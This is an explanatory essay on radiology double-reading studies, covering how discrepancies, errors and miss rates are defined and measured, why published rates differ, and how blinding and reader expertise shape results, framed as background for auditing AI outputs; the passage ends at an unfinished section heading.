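# Double-reading studies of missed findings in radiology, and what they imply for auditing AI outputs

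## What counts as a missed finding, and how a second reading reveals it

In double reading, or second reading, a second radiologist interprets medical images that another radiologist has already interpreted. Hospitals and screening programmes use it to catch mistakes before they harm patients, and researchers use it to estimate how often experts fail to report visible findings. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) traces the idea to the late 1940s, when doctors evaluating mass chest X-rays for tuberculosis compared four types of image and found more variation between readers than between image types. The studies that followed are also relevant to estimating how many errors remain in AI outputs after a person has checked and approved them.

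### The report and the stored image

A radiologist is a doctor who specialises in interpreting X-rays, CT and MRI scans and other images, and who sends a written report to the doctor who asked for them. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2025) call for a named author, the relevant findings and a short conclusion that answers the clinical question, with a ranked list of possible diagnoses where the radiologist is unsure. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, insists that such a report is an opinion. The important abnormalities on a scan are not labelled, and the radiologist has to weigh what the scan shows against the patient's history and earlier images.

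Surgery or autopsy rarely proves whether a radiology report was right, as Bruno (2017) points out in *256 Shades of gray*. If a radiologist reports a mass and a surgeon removes it, a pathologist can check the finding by examining the tissue. But a patient whose scan is reported as normal usually goes home, and no one operates to confirm that nothing was there. Bruno also roughly estimated how many errors go unnoticed. From harm reports filed in Pennsylvania and a national figure of 12 million diagnostic errors a year, he calculated about 19 errors a year for each American radiologist. He then applied a 4% error rate, which he regards as the lowest anyone has measured, to a yearly workload of 18,000 examinations and got about 700 errors. He concludes that the great majority of errors either go undetected or do no harm. The inputs are crude, and the gap between the two estimates doesn't show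 how many errors were undetected and how many were harmless.

Digital archives keep radiology images for years, so a colleague can later examine the same images the first reader saw. When a physician listens to a chest, only her note of what she heard remains. Brady observes that physicians in most other specialties cannot revisit their decisions this way and have therefore published less about their own errors.

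*The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* (Zwaan and Singh, 2015) describes a difficulty that stored images also partly remove. If a doctor diagnoses flu and the patient has pneumonia two days later, the doctor may have missed the pneumonia, or it may not have developed yet. If a chest film was taken on the first day, a second reader can check it for signs of pneumonia. The film shows what was visible that day, but it doesn't settle what a competent reader should have concluded from it.

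### Discrepancy, error and negligence

Suppose the first radiologist reports a clear chest and the second reports a nodule. This is a discrepancy, a difference between two readings of the same images, regardless of whether either is correct. The first reader may have missed a nodule, or the second may have mistaken a blood vessel for one, which is an overcall. Sorantin, Grasser and colleagues (2024) note in *Let us talk about mistakes* that both readers may also be wrong.

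Radiologists sometimes disagree with their own earlier readings as well as with each other's. In a 2010 study at Massachusetts General Hospital, which Brady describes, three experienced abdominal radiologists re-read 60 CT scans, half of which they had originally reported themselves. There were major discrepancies in 26% of comparisons between different radiologists and in 32% of comparisons between a radiologist's own old and new readings. Counting such disagreements does not show which reading was better.

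A discrepancy counts as an error only when someone judges the first reading wrong against a standard. Brady accepts a working definition of error as an interpretation that departs substantially from the consensus of one's peers, but admits that this is loose. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for radiology events and learning meetings* (2020) classify a discrepancy as an error if most radiologists should reasonably have seen the finding, and as only a discrepancy if most would not have reported it without the benefit of later information.

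Under that wording, errors are one kind of discrepancy. The Royal College of Radiologists is now consulting on a revision, *Standards for Radiology Events and Learning Meetings (REALMs)* (2026), in which the two no longer overlap. It defines an error as a definite mistake about an identifiable finding, and a discrepancy as a difference of opinion that reasonable practitioners might legitimately have. A department that adopted the new wording would record fewer discrepancies even if its work didn't change. Studies of second reading mostly use "discrepancy" in the wider sense, which is practical because a reviewer can record a difference without first deciding who was right.

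Medicine more broadly has a similar disagreement over definitions, and Zwaan and Singh compare two of them. Graber and colleagues judge a diagnosis by the more definitive information that eventually arrives, while Singh asks whether the doctor missed an opportunity in the evidence available at the time. A faint shadow that no one could have recognised as cancer until it grew can count as a missed diagnosis on Graber's definition, but not on Singh's.

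Negligence is a legal judgement about conduct. Brady quotes a Wisconsin appeals court, which held that a radiologist may take the care a reasonable radiologist would and still miss an abnormality that colleagues would, on average, have found. Such an error is not negligent. Juries find this hard to accept because they can see the abnormality once someone has pointed it out. Expert witnesses who know the outcome are also prone to hindsight bias, the belief that they would have foreseen it.

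### Not seen, or seen and misjudged

A perceptual error occurs when the radiologist fails to notice an abnormality that is visible in retrospect. An interpretive (or cognitive) error occurs when the radiologist notices the abnormality but misjudges what it means. According to Brady, 60–80% of errors are perceptual and 20–40% are interpretive.

Radiologists sometimes miss findings that are easy to see. Bruno reproduces a chest X-ray showing a swallowed coin in the oesophagus, which a skilled subspecialist missed twice. Radiologists can also miss what they have looked at directly. Elizabeth Krupinski of Emory University and her colleagues tracked radiologists' eyes and found that they had looked at abnormalities, sometimes several times, without being aware of having seen them, according to *Human Error In Radiology*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America. In another pattern,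 called "satisfaction of search", the reader finds one abnormality and stops looking hard for others. Brady shows a CT scan on which the radiologist reported cancer spread to the lungs and lymph nodes but left out a deposit in the pancreas.

A miss is a finding that is visible on the images but absent from the report. *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* (2023) uses the word only for perceptual errors, but a second reader often cannot tell a perceptual error from an interpretive one. A radiologist who sees a nodule, takes it for an old scar and leaves it out produces the same report as one who never saw it. So the 60–80% figure probably rests in part on reviewers' guesses about whether the original radiologist saw the finding.

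### Why the error rate is both 4% and 30%

Brady repeats two error rates from Leonard Berlin, a radiologist who has written extensively on error and malpractice: 3–5% in everyday practice and an average of 30% in retrospective studies. The rates differ mostly because they have different denominators.

Take 100 chest films, 4 of them abnormal, and a reader who finds 2 of the 4 and raises no false alarms. The reader is wrong on 2 films in 100, an error rate of 2%. The same reader has missed 2 of the 4 abnormal films, an error rate of 50%. Both sums are correct. L. Henry Garland, the Californian radiologist who opened this field with *On the scientific evaluation of diagnostic procedures* (1949), worked through a fuller version in a 1959 paper. Of 100 films, 10 are abnormal. The reader misses 3 of these and overcalls 2 of the 90 normal ones. That is 5 wrong films in 100, or 5%, and 3 missed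 out of 10, or 30%. (Garland also gave a combined rate of about 32%, which adds fractions of two different totals and is best left alone.)

The studies with miss rates around 30% mostly use images that the researchers already know are abnormal, so every case contains something to miss. The studies with rates of 3–5% count errors as a share of all reports from a period of ordinary work, including normal ones. A miss rate of 30% becomes 4% of all reports if about 13% of examinations contain an abnormality and no one reports an abnormality that isn't there. The different denominators could therefore explain the gap, but the two groups of studies also differ in other ways. Researchers may pick harder cases for an experiment than a department sees in a typical week. In everyday work, the errors counted are usually those a second reader noticed, so a finding that both readers miss isn't counted.

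Which figure matters depends on the question. A patient with a tumour wants to know the chance that the radiologist will miss it, which the 3–5% rate doesn't measure. Someone counting faulty reports needs that everyday rate. Brady applies 4% to the world's billion annual examinations and gets about 40 million radiologist errors a year; applying 30% instead would be wrong.

Different denominators cause the same confusion in the classification of errors. Brady reports that under-reading, where the radiologist does not report a visible abnormality, made up 42% of errors in a series by Kim and Mansfield from a US Army medical centre. Sorantin and colleagues, citing the same classification, give 82%. The first figure is a share of 1,269 errors, and the second appears to be a share of 656 cases, many with more than one error. The two figures roughly agree, since 42% of 1,269 is about 533, which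 is 81% of 656.

### Sensitivity, specificity and kappa

Researchers avoid some of this by reporting two rates instead of one. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal cases that the reader reports as abnormal, and the miss rate is the remaining share. Specificity is the share of normal cases that the reader reports as normal. In Garland's 1959 example, sensitivity is 7 out of 10, or 70%, and specificity is 88 out of 90, or about 98%. Adding another thousand normal films would lower the overall error rate but leave sensitivity unchanged. But both measures require someone to know which films are truly abnormal.

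Kappa measures agreement between two raters and needs no knowledge of the truth. Say two reviewers check the same 100 reports for errors. Each flags 5, and they flag the same 2. Both pass 92 reports, so they agree on 94 out of 100, which sounds close to unanimous. But two reviewers who each flagged 5% of reports at random would mostly agree as well, because both would pass nearly everything. The agreement to expect by chance is

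0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905

or 90.5%. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, as a fraction of the most that was possible beyond chance:

(0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

On this scale, 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. Consistent with the low value, the two reviewers agreed on only 2 of the 8 reports that at least one of them flagged.

Even a high kappa would not show that the reviewers were right, because two readers who agree may share the same wrong interpretation. Burti, Zotti and colleagues (2026) give this warning in *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging*, which draws on the human medical literature.

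### Arranging the second reading

Geijer and Geijer sort out a confusing set of practices that all go by the name of double reading. The main ones are these.

| Arrangement | What the readers do |
|---|---|
| Independent | Each interprets the images without the other's report. In screening, one positive reading is enough to send the patient for further tests (the "or" rule). |
| With sight of the first report | The second radiologist knows what the first one wrote before confirming or changing it. |
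| Consensus | Two radiologists settle on a single reading together. |
| Arbitration | A third reader considers each disagreement and decides it. |
| Pseudo-arbitration | A third reader interprets the images without knowing where the first two disagreed, and this reading casts the deciding vote. |
| Subspecialist over-reading | A radiologist with narrower expertise, such as a neuroradiologist, re-reads the images. |

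How the two readings are combined affects the result. In a Dutch study that Geijer and Geijer include, Quekel and colleagues tested several arrangements for detecting lung cancer on 100 chest X-rays. Single readers had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 92%. Combining two independent readings raised sensitivity to 46% and lowered specificity to 87%. Two radiologists reading together reached 37% and 92%, barely better than one alone. The "or" rule keeps everything that either reader finds, including false alarms, whereas two radiologists who discuss the images can persuade each other to dismiss both real findings and false alarms.

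A second reader who sees the first report may well miss more of its errors, which would lead the study to undercount them. Sorantin and colleagues call it "alliterative bias" when a radiologist repeats a wrong impression from an earlier report.

Subspecialists generally change more reports. Across 46 studies, Geijer and Geijer found discrepancy rates from 0.4% to 22%, and the 22% came from paediatric subspecialists re-reading images that others had referred to a children's hospital. But the 0.4% also came from subspecialists: neuroradiologists re-read 1,081 emergency head CTs and found four clinically significant errors, well under the 4% that Bruno takes as a floor. When subspecialists disagree with the first report, they are usually right. Where a final diagnosis was available, the paediatric readers were more accurate than the first report in 90% of cases, and in another study neuroradiologists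 were more accurate in 84%. A researcher who treats the subspecialist's reading as the truth will therefore probably attribute some errors to the wrong reader.

### What stands in for the truth

The reference standard is whatever a study treats as the truth when it marks readings right or wrong. The options Burti and colleagues list are examination of tissue or cells, findings at surgery, laboratory tests, follow-up of the patient over time, and repeat or alternative imaging. For instance, several studies in the literature the table draws on checked barium X-rays of the bowel against endoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera.

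None of these is perfect. Brady notes that colonoscopy is itself subject to error, and Bruno cites studies in which pathologists who re-examined the same specimens reached different diagnoses. Follow-up takes time, and a disease that appears a year later may not have been present on the day of the scan.

When no firmer reference standard exists, researchers rely on a panel of experts or on the second reader alone. Bruno objects that peers typically reach consensus after they know the outcome, and so make too little allowance for how uncertain the images looked beforehand. Burti and colleagues go further, arguing that consensus and double reading can identify disagreement but should not replace a reference standard for judging whether a diagnosis was correct.

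## Experiments in which many radiologists read the same images

The most direct way to find out how much radiologists differ is to have several of them interpret the same images separately, then compare their reports. Researchers choose the films or scans, often ones with known diagnoses, and the radiologists read them outside their normal work. Because the images are the same, any differences in the reports come from the readers.

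### The tuberculosis film trials

The first large experiment of this kind began as a comparison of equipment. After the Second World War the US Veterans Administration had chest X-rays of millions of soldiers, and it wanted to know which type of film was best for finding tuberculosis, according to Lysen (2023) in *Errors and fallibility in radiology*. Yerushalmy (1947) describes the trial in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*. All 1,256 people at one Veterans Administration institution had four chest X-rays: two miniature types, a full-size paper negative and the standard full-size celluloid film. Five radiologists and chest specialists read each set independently, then read the celluloid films again two to three months later.

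Researchers usually analysed such a trial by treating the celluloid film as the truth and relying on one expert. A reader labelled N judged that 59 celluloid films suggested tuberculosis, then missed between 24% and 30% of the same people on the three cheaper types. These misses are weak evidence against the cheaper films, because N was almost as inconsistent on the celluloid films alone. He missed 22% of the films on his first reading that he called positive on his second. The other readers also disagreed with N about which film type worked best, and on the celluloid films one reader found fewer than 60 positives while another found 100.

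Yerushalmy therefore pooled 20 readings for each person (five readers, four film types) and counted a person as positive if at least 11 of the 20 were positive. For the 62 people who met this threshold, readers gave 259 positive readings out of a possible 310 on each of the three cheaper film types and 250 on the celluloid film, so the choice of film made almost no difference. The readers differed from one another much more than the films did. By the paper's tallies, 262 people had at least one positive reading, but only 21 had 20 positive readings.

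For the 41 positive people whose readings weren't unanimous, the average chance that a reading missed the abnormality was 0.276. The real chance may have been higher, because a chest with a lesion that most readers missed would have had fewer than 11 positive readings and been counted as healthy. Radiologists who re-examined two people just below the cut-off agreed that both were positive. But the reference standard was only a majority opinion about shadows on film, and some of the 62 may not have had tuberculosis.

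In an editorial in the same issue, *Evaluating Roentgenographic Techniques*, Weber (1947) blamed film reading rather than film size. He added that the lesions were faint and small, as most are in mass surveys, so the results don't apply to obvious disease.

L. Henry Garland's 1949 paper extended the work. Lysen summarizes the two reports together, giving disagreement rates of about 30% between readers and about 20% between one reader's earlier and later readings. These are probably percentages of the films that someone called positive, as N's 22% was. They can't be percentages of all the films in the first trial. No reader called more than 100 of the 1,256 celluloid films positive, so two readers could disagree on at most 200 of them, or 16%.

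Researchers in Denmark and the Netherlands soon repeated the experiment, and many later studies reported similar figures. The figure for self-disagreement may even be too low. In 1960, Britain's National Coal Board studied repeat readings of miners' X-rays and found that doctors tended to remember films from months before, especially the doubtful ones.

### What a second reader gains and costs

Garland had suggested a second reading as a remedy, and Yerushalmy reported in 1950 that it reduced errors. In 1978 Hessel and colleagues had eight radiologists read 100 chest films independently, then compared several ways of combining their reports. According to Geijer and Geijer, the best method overall was pseudo-arbitration, in which a third reader who is unaware of the disagreement casts the deciding vote. It cut errors by 37% and raised correct interpretations by 18%, but each error-free interpretation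 cost 19% more. If every interpretation was either correct or wrong, these percentages imply that single readers were wrong about a third of the time and that pseudo-arbitration reduced this to about a fifth.

The Dutch lung cancer study from the previous section shows more clearly what a second reader adds. In *Detection of lung cancer on the chest radiograph*, Quekel and colleagues (2001) showed 14 doctors the X-rays of 30 people with lung cancer, 35 with other heart or lung diseases and 35 with no abnormality. The ten experienced radiologists among them found 36% of the cancers on average. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.38 with one another and 0.54 with their own earlier readings. Across all 14 readers, the share of cancers found ranged from 20% to 60%, according to a companion paper by Quekel and colleagues (2001). Four months later, half of the 14 read the films again with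 earlier X-rays and clinical information, which made little difference.

Two independent readers found more of the cancers than one did, but anyone can find more by calling more films suspicious. Quekel and colleagues therefore also calculated an odds ratio, which compares the odds that a reader flags a film with cancer to the odds that the reader flags one without:

[sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] ÷ [(1 − specificity) / specificity]

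For a single reader, this ratio is (0.33 / 0.67) ÷ (0.08 / 0.92), or about 5.7. A reader who only becomes quicker to suspect cancer will raise sensitivity, lower specificity and leave the ratio roughly unchanged. Independent double reading improved the ratio by only 4%, so most of the gain from a second independent reader could have come from one reader with a lower threshold for suspicion. Joint reading, in which pairs of doctors looked together at the films they had disagreed about, improved the ratio by 14%, although it found fewer cancers than independent double reading.

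The same calculation helps interpret three other studies in Geijer and Geijer's review. Markus and colleagues (1990) and Canon and colleagues (2003) studied barium enemas, which are X-rays of the bowel, and Warren and colleagues (2005) studied MRI of the breast.

| Study | Cases | Sensitivity, one reader → two | Specificity, one reader → two | Odds ratio, one reader → two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quekel, chest X-ray, independent | 100 | 33% → 46% | 92% → 87% | 5.7 → 5.7 |
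| Quekel, chest X-ray, joint | 100 | 33% → 37% | 92% → 92% | 5.7 → 6.8 |
| Markus, barium enema | 60 | 68% → 82% | 96% → 91% | 51 → 46 |
| Canon, barium enema, joint | 994 | 76% → 76% | 91% → 86% | 32 → 19 |
| Warren, breast MRI, independent | 1,541 | 80% → 91% | 88% → 81% | 29 → 43 |

The odds ratios in the table come from rounded percentages, so the Quekel rows don't exactly match the 4% and 14% above. The Markus study is too small for its fall from 51 to 46 to mean much. The second reader clearly improved the ability to tell diseased from healthy cases only in the breast MRI study. In Canon's study, the pair found no more disease than one reader and raised more false alarms.

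Wormanns and colleagues counted lung nodules, small round spots that are sometimes early cancers, on CT scans. Their 2004 paper covers nine patients with 457 nodules. One reader found 54% of the nodules, and two independent readers together found 67%. In the 2005 paper, also on nine patients with 457 nodules, one reader found 64%, two found 79% and three found 87%. The third reader added about half as much as the second. The single-reader results differ by ten percentage points between the papers, nearly as much as the 13 points the second reader added in the 2004 paper. Because all 457 nodules came from nine people, one patient with many hard-to-see nodules could shift the result considerably.

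Some of the benefit of double reading may come from the second look rather than the second person. In *Gains in accuracy from averaging ratings of abnormality* (Swensson, Gur and colleagues, 1999), six radiologists each rated 529 chest films six times for five kinds of abnormality. Averaging a radiologist's own six ratings produced a 30% relative gain in accuracy, measured as the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that an abnormal film gets a higher rating than a normal one. The repeat readings added no new expertise, so the gain must have come from averaging out lapses that varied from one reading to the next.

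### The gorilla in the lung scan

Averaging across readers doesn't help when nearly all of them miss the same object. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search chest CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24, or 83%, did not notice it. Eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked directly at it.

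The 83% is not a miss rate for unexpected disease, because radiologists are not trained to recognise gorillas on CT scans, and missing one does not mean they failed at the task they were given. The result is still troubling for double reading, because a second reader with the same instructions would usually have missed the gorilla too. If two of the 24 radiologists are chosen at random, there is a 69% chance that neither saw it.

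Readers also look at real cancers without reporting them. In *Detection or decision errors?*, researchers recorded where radiology readers looked while they searched verified chest X-rays for early lung cancer. The readers looked directly at most of the nodules. A nodule's conspicuousness, judged by its physical characteristics, poorly predicted how well readers did. Making abnormalities easier to see would therefore prevent only some of the misses.

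### One patient at ten MRI centres

In *Variability in diagnostic error rates of 10 MRI centers* (2017), Herzog and colleagues sent one patient to ten centres instead of sending one set of images to many readers. The patient, a 63-year-old woman with low back pain and nerve symptoms in her right leg, had her lower spine scanned at all ten within three weeks. The ten reports contained 49 distinct findings. None appeared in all ten reports, and about a third appeared in only one. Agreement across all the findings, measured by kappa, was 0.20. The average report missed about 11 of the 25 findings on the researchers' own list, a miss rate of 44%.

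The result is striking, but it comes from a single patient whose spine had many problems. Each centre also took its own images, so differences between scanners and settings may explain some of the disagreement. And a radiologist may notice mild disc wear but leave it out because it seems unimportant, which would be counted as a miss in the comparison against a list.

### From the test set to daily work

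Shore (2007), in *Why Has Evidence of Error-Filled Diagnostic Medicine Not Led to Changes*, warns that tests made up of abnormal cases can measure how much doctors vary but not the error rate of clinical practice. The denominators differ, and the test cases may also be harder than those in ordinary practice. Doctors had at first missed all 30 of the cancers in Quekel's test in practice, so the 33% sensitivity on those films is a poor estimate of how often radiologists find lung cancers in general, many of which are easier to see.

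Double reading also adds more false alarms for each additional cancer found when the disease is rarer. In Quekel's test, a second independent reader added about one false alarm for each additional cancer. If the same readers screened 1,000 people, 5 of whom had lung cancer, and performed as they did in the test, the second reader would find 0.65 more cancers on average and raise about 50 more false alarms, which is more than 75 for each additional cancer.

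But readers may perform differently when disease is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. This suggests that a test set with plenty of disease makes radiologists look better than they are in daily screening. But the two settings differed in more than the amount of cancer, since the readers in the later session were taking part in an experiment rather than doing their normal work.

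David Gur and colleagues found a difference in the other direction, which they called the "laboratory" effect. For a 2008 paper, nine experienced radiologists re-read mammograms that they had originally read in the clinic. On average, they had performed significantly better in the clinic than in the experiment, and had differed less from one another. One possible reason is that readers are less careful in an experiment because no patient's care depends on their answers. There is no standard correction for converting a test-set miss rate into an everyday one.

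An earlier experiment by Gur and colleagues, *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* (2003), found that prevalence had no significant effect on accuracy. In it, 14 readers interpreted chest X-rays while the researchers varied the share with a given abnormality from 2% to 28%. This doesn't necessarily contradict the mammography result. Cancer is rarer than 2% in breast screening, and the 2003 study measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve. That area stays about the same if readers simply become more reluctant to call anything abnormal, even though they would then miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms.

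Experiments also have readers judge films separately, whereas doctors in the 1950s were already discussing doubtful films with colleagues. Lysen argues that this difference from normal practice is one reason double reading did not spread in that decade, along with the extra workload and radiologists' reluctance to let cheaper, non-medical staff read films. When researchers began to study joint discussion, it appeared to reduce inconsistencies more than separate readings did.

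## Second readings of reports from everyday practice

A radiology department can avoid the artificial conditions of a test set by checking reports it has already issued, which radiologists wrote during their ordinary work on real patients. Other radiologists reinterpret the images for a sample of these reports. The result is the share of all sampled examinations on which the two readings differ, so it should be compared with the everyday error rate of 3–5%.

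Researchers count discrepancies, which don't translate directly into errors. In 1999, Robinson and colleagues in Britain had three radiologists independently read 402 X-rays of emergency patients. Geijer and Geijer give the rate of major disagreement as 5–9%. When two readers contradict each other on a question that has a right answer, at least one of them is wrong, so the average reader's error rate must be at least half the disagreement rate, or about 2.5–4.5%. Robinson estimated 3–6% per reader, a figure Brady repeats. Half the disagreement rate is only a minimum, because a fracture that both readers miss causes no disagreement.

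### Why published rates run from 0.4% to 22%

Geijer and Geijer's review covers 46 of the 1,610 papers found in a January 2017 search. The reviewers excluded studies that dealt only with screening, mammography or trainees' reports, and they did not grade the remaining studies for quality. They also did not average the results, because researchers had defined a clinically important discrepancy in too many ways. Their range of 0.4% to 22% therefore reflects differences among the studies rather than uncertainty around a single estimate. In one study in the review, the rate was above 22%, as neuroradiologists changed the interpretation of 41% of 136 scans of patients with head and neck cancer.

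Disagreement rates in the large studies of general work are much closer together. Siegle and colleagues (1998) had a team of quality-control radiologists re-read 11,094 examinations from six departments and found an average disagreement rate of 4.4%. Soffa and colleagues (2004) had two radiologists independently read 3,763 general X-rays as part of a quality programme and found significant disagreement in 3%. Agrawal and colleagues (2017) arranged parallel readings of 3,779 emergency examinations that radiologists were reporting remotely, and found disagreement in 3.8%. All three rates fall within the usual 3–5%.

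Studies of specialised work vary far more, even when they cover the same part of the body. The table compares six studies of the head, neck and nervous system. Four are from Geijer and Geijer's review: Jordan (2006), Lian (2011), Zan (2010) and Briggs (2008). The other two are *Quality Control in Neuroradiology* (Babiarz and Yousem, 2012) and *Interobserver Agreement in the Interpretation of Outpatient Head CT Scans* (Guérin, Jamali and colleagues, 2015).

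| Study | Scans | How the second reading worked | Main discrepancy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 1,081 emergency head CTs | Neuroradiologists reviewed the original reports | 0.4% |
| Babiarz and Yousem | 1,000 neuroradiology examinations | Neuroradiologists reviewed colleagues' earlier scans and reports | 2% |
| Lian | 503 CT scans of head and neck arteries | Two neuroradiologists, blinded, re-read a neuroradiologist's cases together | 4% |
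| Zan | 4,534 neurological CT and MRI scans | Neuroradiologists reinterpreted scans that others had reported elsewhere | 7.7% |
| Briggs | 506 neurological CT and MRI scans | Neuroradiologists gave second opinions on general radiologists' reports | 13% |
| Guérin and colleagues | 119 outpatient head CTs | Neuroradiologists re-read colleagues' cases without seeing the first report | 15% |

(Lian's team gave a miss rate of 5.2%, which counts 26 discrepancies in 20 cases. The table counts the cases.)

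The highest rate, from Guérin and colleagues in Montreal, is almost 40 times the lowest, from Jordan's study. The radiologists' skill is unlikely to have differed that much. The studies differ in which scans the second readers received, who those readers were, whether they saw the first report and how serious a difference had to be before it counted.

### Which scans the second readers receive

The 22% came from re-reading 773 referred examinations at a children's hospital. Bisset and Crowe (2014), also in the review, had a paediatric radiologist re-read 3,865 X-rays of children's limbs and found errors in only 2.7%. The second readers were paediatric specialists in both studies, but the patients were very different. Children referred from another hospital often have complicated illnesses, so their images contain more findings for two readers to disagree about than limb X-rays, many of which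 serve only to rule out a fracture.

The rate of major discrepancies also varies by body part. Guérin and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of CT studies by Wu and colleagues, who found major discrepancies in 0.8% of head scans and 0.7% of spine scans, but in 2.8% of chest scans and 2.6% of abdominal scans. This may partly explain why Jordan's rate for emergency head CTs was so low.

In some studies the first radiologist decides which scans get a second reading. This is common practice in Norway, where surveyed radiologists reported that a third of examinations were double-read. *Radiologist-initiated double reading of abdominal CT* (Lauritzen and colleagues, 2016) compared the preliminary and final reports for 1,071 CT scans of surgical patients at five Norwegian hospitals, all double-read at the first radiologist's request. The second reading led to clinically important changes in 146 reports,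 or 14%. Three of the changes called for immediate action, 35 implied a different treatment and 108 implied further investigations. About four in five of the important changes increased the reported severity of the findings. A companion study of 1,023 chest CTs found important changes in 9%.

The 14% probably overstates the rate for abdominal CTs in general, since radiologists presumably ask for help with the harder ones. But a radiologist who overlooks a tumour and feels confident in her report has no reason to ask a colleague to check it, so the sample leaves out her miss. Lauritzen's figure shows how useful a second opinion is when the first reader wants one, but it can't be used to estimate how many errors remain in reports that radiologists were happy to sign alone.

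Random sampling does cover those reports. *Telemedicine-based system for quality management and peer review in radiology* describes a large example from Moscow. In a little over a year from August 2016, the city's municipal outpatient hospitals uploaded 380,515 CT and MRI examinations, and the organisers picked 23,199 at random for two or three experts to re-read. If one expert considered a discrepancy significant, the system sent the examination to another, and a third settled any disagreement between them. Few health services would re-read so many. Geijer and Geijer cite an estimate that double reading a third of all examinations took up 20–25% of working hours in the departments concerned.

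### Who reads them again

Briggs and Babiarz both used neuroradiologists as second readers, but Briggs's checked general radiologists and Babiarz's checked one another. Briggs found major discrepancies in 13% of cases and minor ones in another 21%, while Babiarz found clinically significant ones in 2%. The gap between 13% and 2% may overstate how many more serious mistakes generalists make, because Briggs studied a second-opinion service, which probably received difficult cases, and Babiarz's readers all worked at one institution, where they may have picked up the same habits and blind spots.

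Bell and Patel (2014) provide a better test of how much the second reader's expertise matters. At their hospital, radiologists who did not specialise in the abdomen reported body CTs after hours, and colleagues with more abdominal expertise reviewed the reports later. Some reviewers belonged mainly to the abdominal imaging division, and others were secondary members whose main work was elsewhere. Here are the results that Geijer and Geijer give for the two groups:

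| Reviewers | Reports reviewed | Major discrepancies |
|---|---|---|
| Primary members of the division | 742 | 4.4% |
| Secondary members of the division | 561 | 2.0% |

If the two groups reviewed similar cases, the quality of the original reports can't explain the difference. Either the secondary members overlooked about half of the major discrepancies that the primary members would have recorded, or the primary members were more willing to call a discrepancy major. Either explanation fits the figures, but a department that used only secondary members would have reported less than half the error rate for the same work. Lauritzen and colleagues found a similar pattern in Norway, where important changes were more frequent when the second reader was an abdominal radiologist and less frequent when the first reader was one.

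Geijer and Geijer warn that using the specialist's reading as the reference standard may also inflate the discrepancy rate, since the specialist decides what the report should have included. Specialists also make mistakes. Lindgren and colleagues (2014) had a subspecialist re-read 398 abdominal examinations from other institutions. The first reports had discrepancies of high clinical impact in 5% of cases and of medium impact in 7.5%, but the second reader had medium-impact discrepancies in 2%. Eurin and colleagues (2012) studied whole-body CTs of 177 injured patients, which a second reader reviewed without knowing the initial findings. The second reader found injuries, mostly minor, that the first reading had missed in 85 patients, but also missed injuries in 14 patients.

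### Whether the second reader sees the first report

Babiarz and Yousem built their study into daily work. When patients returned for follow-up scans, neuroradiologists at a university hospital also reviewed a random selection of the earlier scans and their reports. This added little work, because radiologists normally compare a new scan with the old one. But a reader who starts from a colleague's report may just look for confirmation of it. The miss rate was only 2%, even though the newer scan could have made old misses easier to spot.

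In Montreal, Guérin and colleagues randomly selected 119 outpatient head CTs over a year and returned each one to the next day's worklist as if it were new, with the first report hidden. The eight neuroradiologists knew that a study was under way, but too few of their scans belonged to it for them to guess which ones. The researchers had expected discrepancies in about 5% of cases, but in 18 cases (15%) one report omitted or contradicted a clinically relevant finding in the other. In another 11 cases, both readers reported the finding but disagreed about its location or severity. The sample was small, so chance alone could put the true rate of omissions and contradictions anywhere between about 10% and 23%, though even 10% is far above 2%.

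Readers still agreed very closely on whether a scan showed any relevant abnormality, with a kappa of 0.86. This was possible because many patients were returning with known disease. Two readers could both report a tumour, and so agree that the scan was abnormal, while one thought it had grown and the other that it was stable. Most of the 18 cases were disagreements of this sort, about whether a known problem had changed, returned or cleared up. An audit that recorded only "normal" or "abnormal" would not have detected them.

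Part of the gap between 2% and 15% comes from what the studies counted. Babiarz and Yousem counted clinically significant discrepancies. Guérin and colleagues counted any omission or contradiction about a relevant finding, and most of these had little effect on the patient's care. But the meta-analysis by Wu and colleagues suggests that hiding the first report also matters. Major discrepancies averaged 2.0% in studies where the second reader saw the first report and 12.1% in studies where the reader did not. The 12.1% average is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.4% to 29.4%, and the blinded studies may have differed in other ways.

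Blinding doesn't always produce a high rate of disagreement. Soffa's two radiologists read independently and disagreed significantly in only 3% of cases, and the second reader in the study of children's limbs didn't know what the first report contained. Both studies used plain X-rays, which give readers less to disagree about than the many images in a CT scan. Guérin and colleagues offer another explanation for low rates in larger blinded studies. They suspect that the senior radiologist who compares the two reports is lenient because colleagues are under review, and records only the most serious differences.

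A blind second reading also picks up variation unrelated to either reader's skill. The clearest evidence is the 2010 Massachusetts General Hospital study by Abujudeh and colleagues, in which three radiologists re-read their own and colleagues' abdominal CTs. Some accounts give the number of scans as 60 and others as 90. The two figures are consistent if each radiologist had originally reported 30 scans, for a total of 90, and then re-read those 30 plus 30 that colleagues had reported.

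Reviewers also disagree about which rate is higher. Brady reports that radiologists disagreed with a colleague's reading 26% of the time and with their own earlier reading 32% of the time, while Bruno gives the higher figure for disagreement between colleagues. Brady's version is more likely to be right, since people expect more disagreement between colleagues, and someone working from memory would tend to swap the figures to match. The order matters little, however, because with 90 re-readings of each kind, a difference of six percentage points is about five readings, well within what chance would produce.

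If a second reader found major discrepancies in a quarter of a hospital's abdominal CTs, the hospital could not conclude that its radiologists were performing poorly, because it might find just as many if the original radiologists reread the same scans themselves.

### How serious a difference has to be

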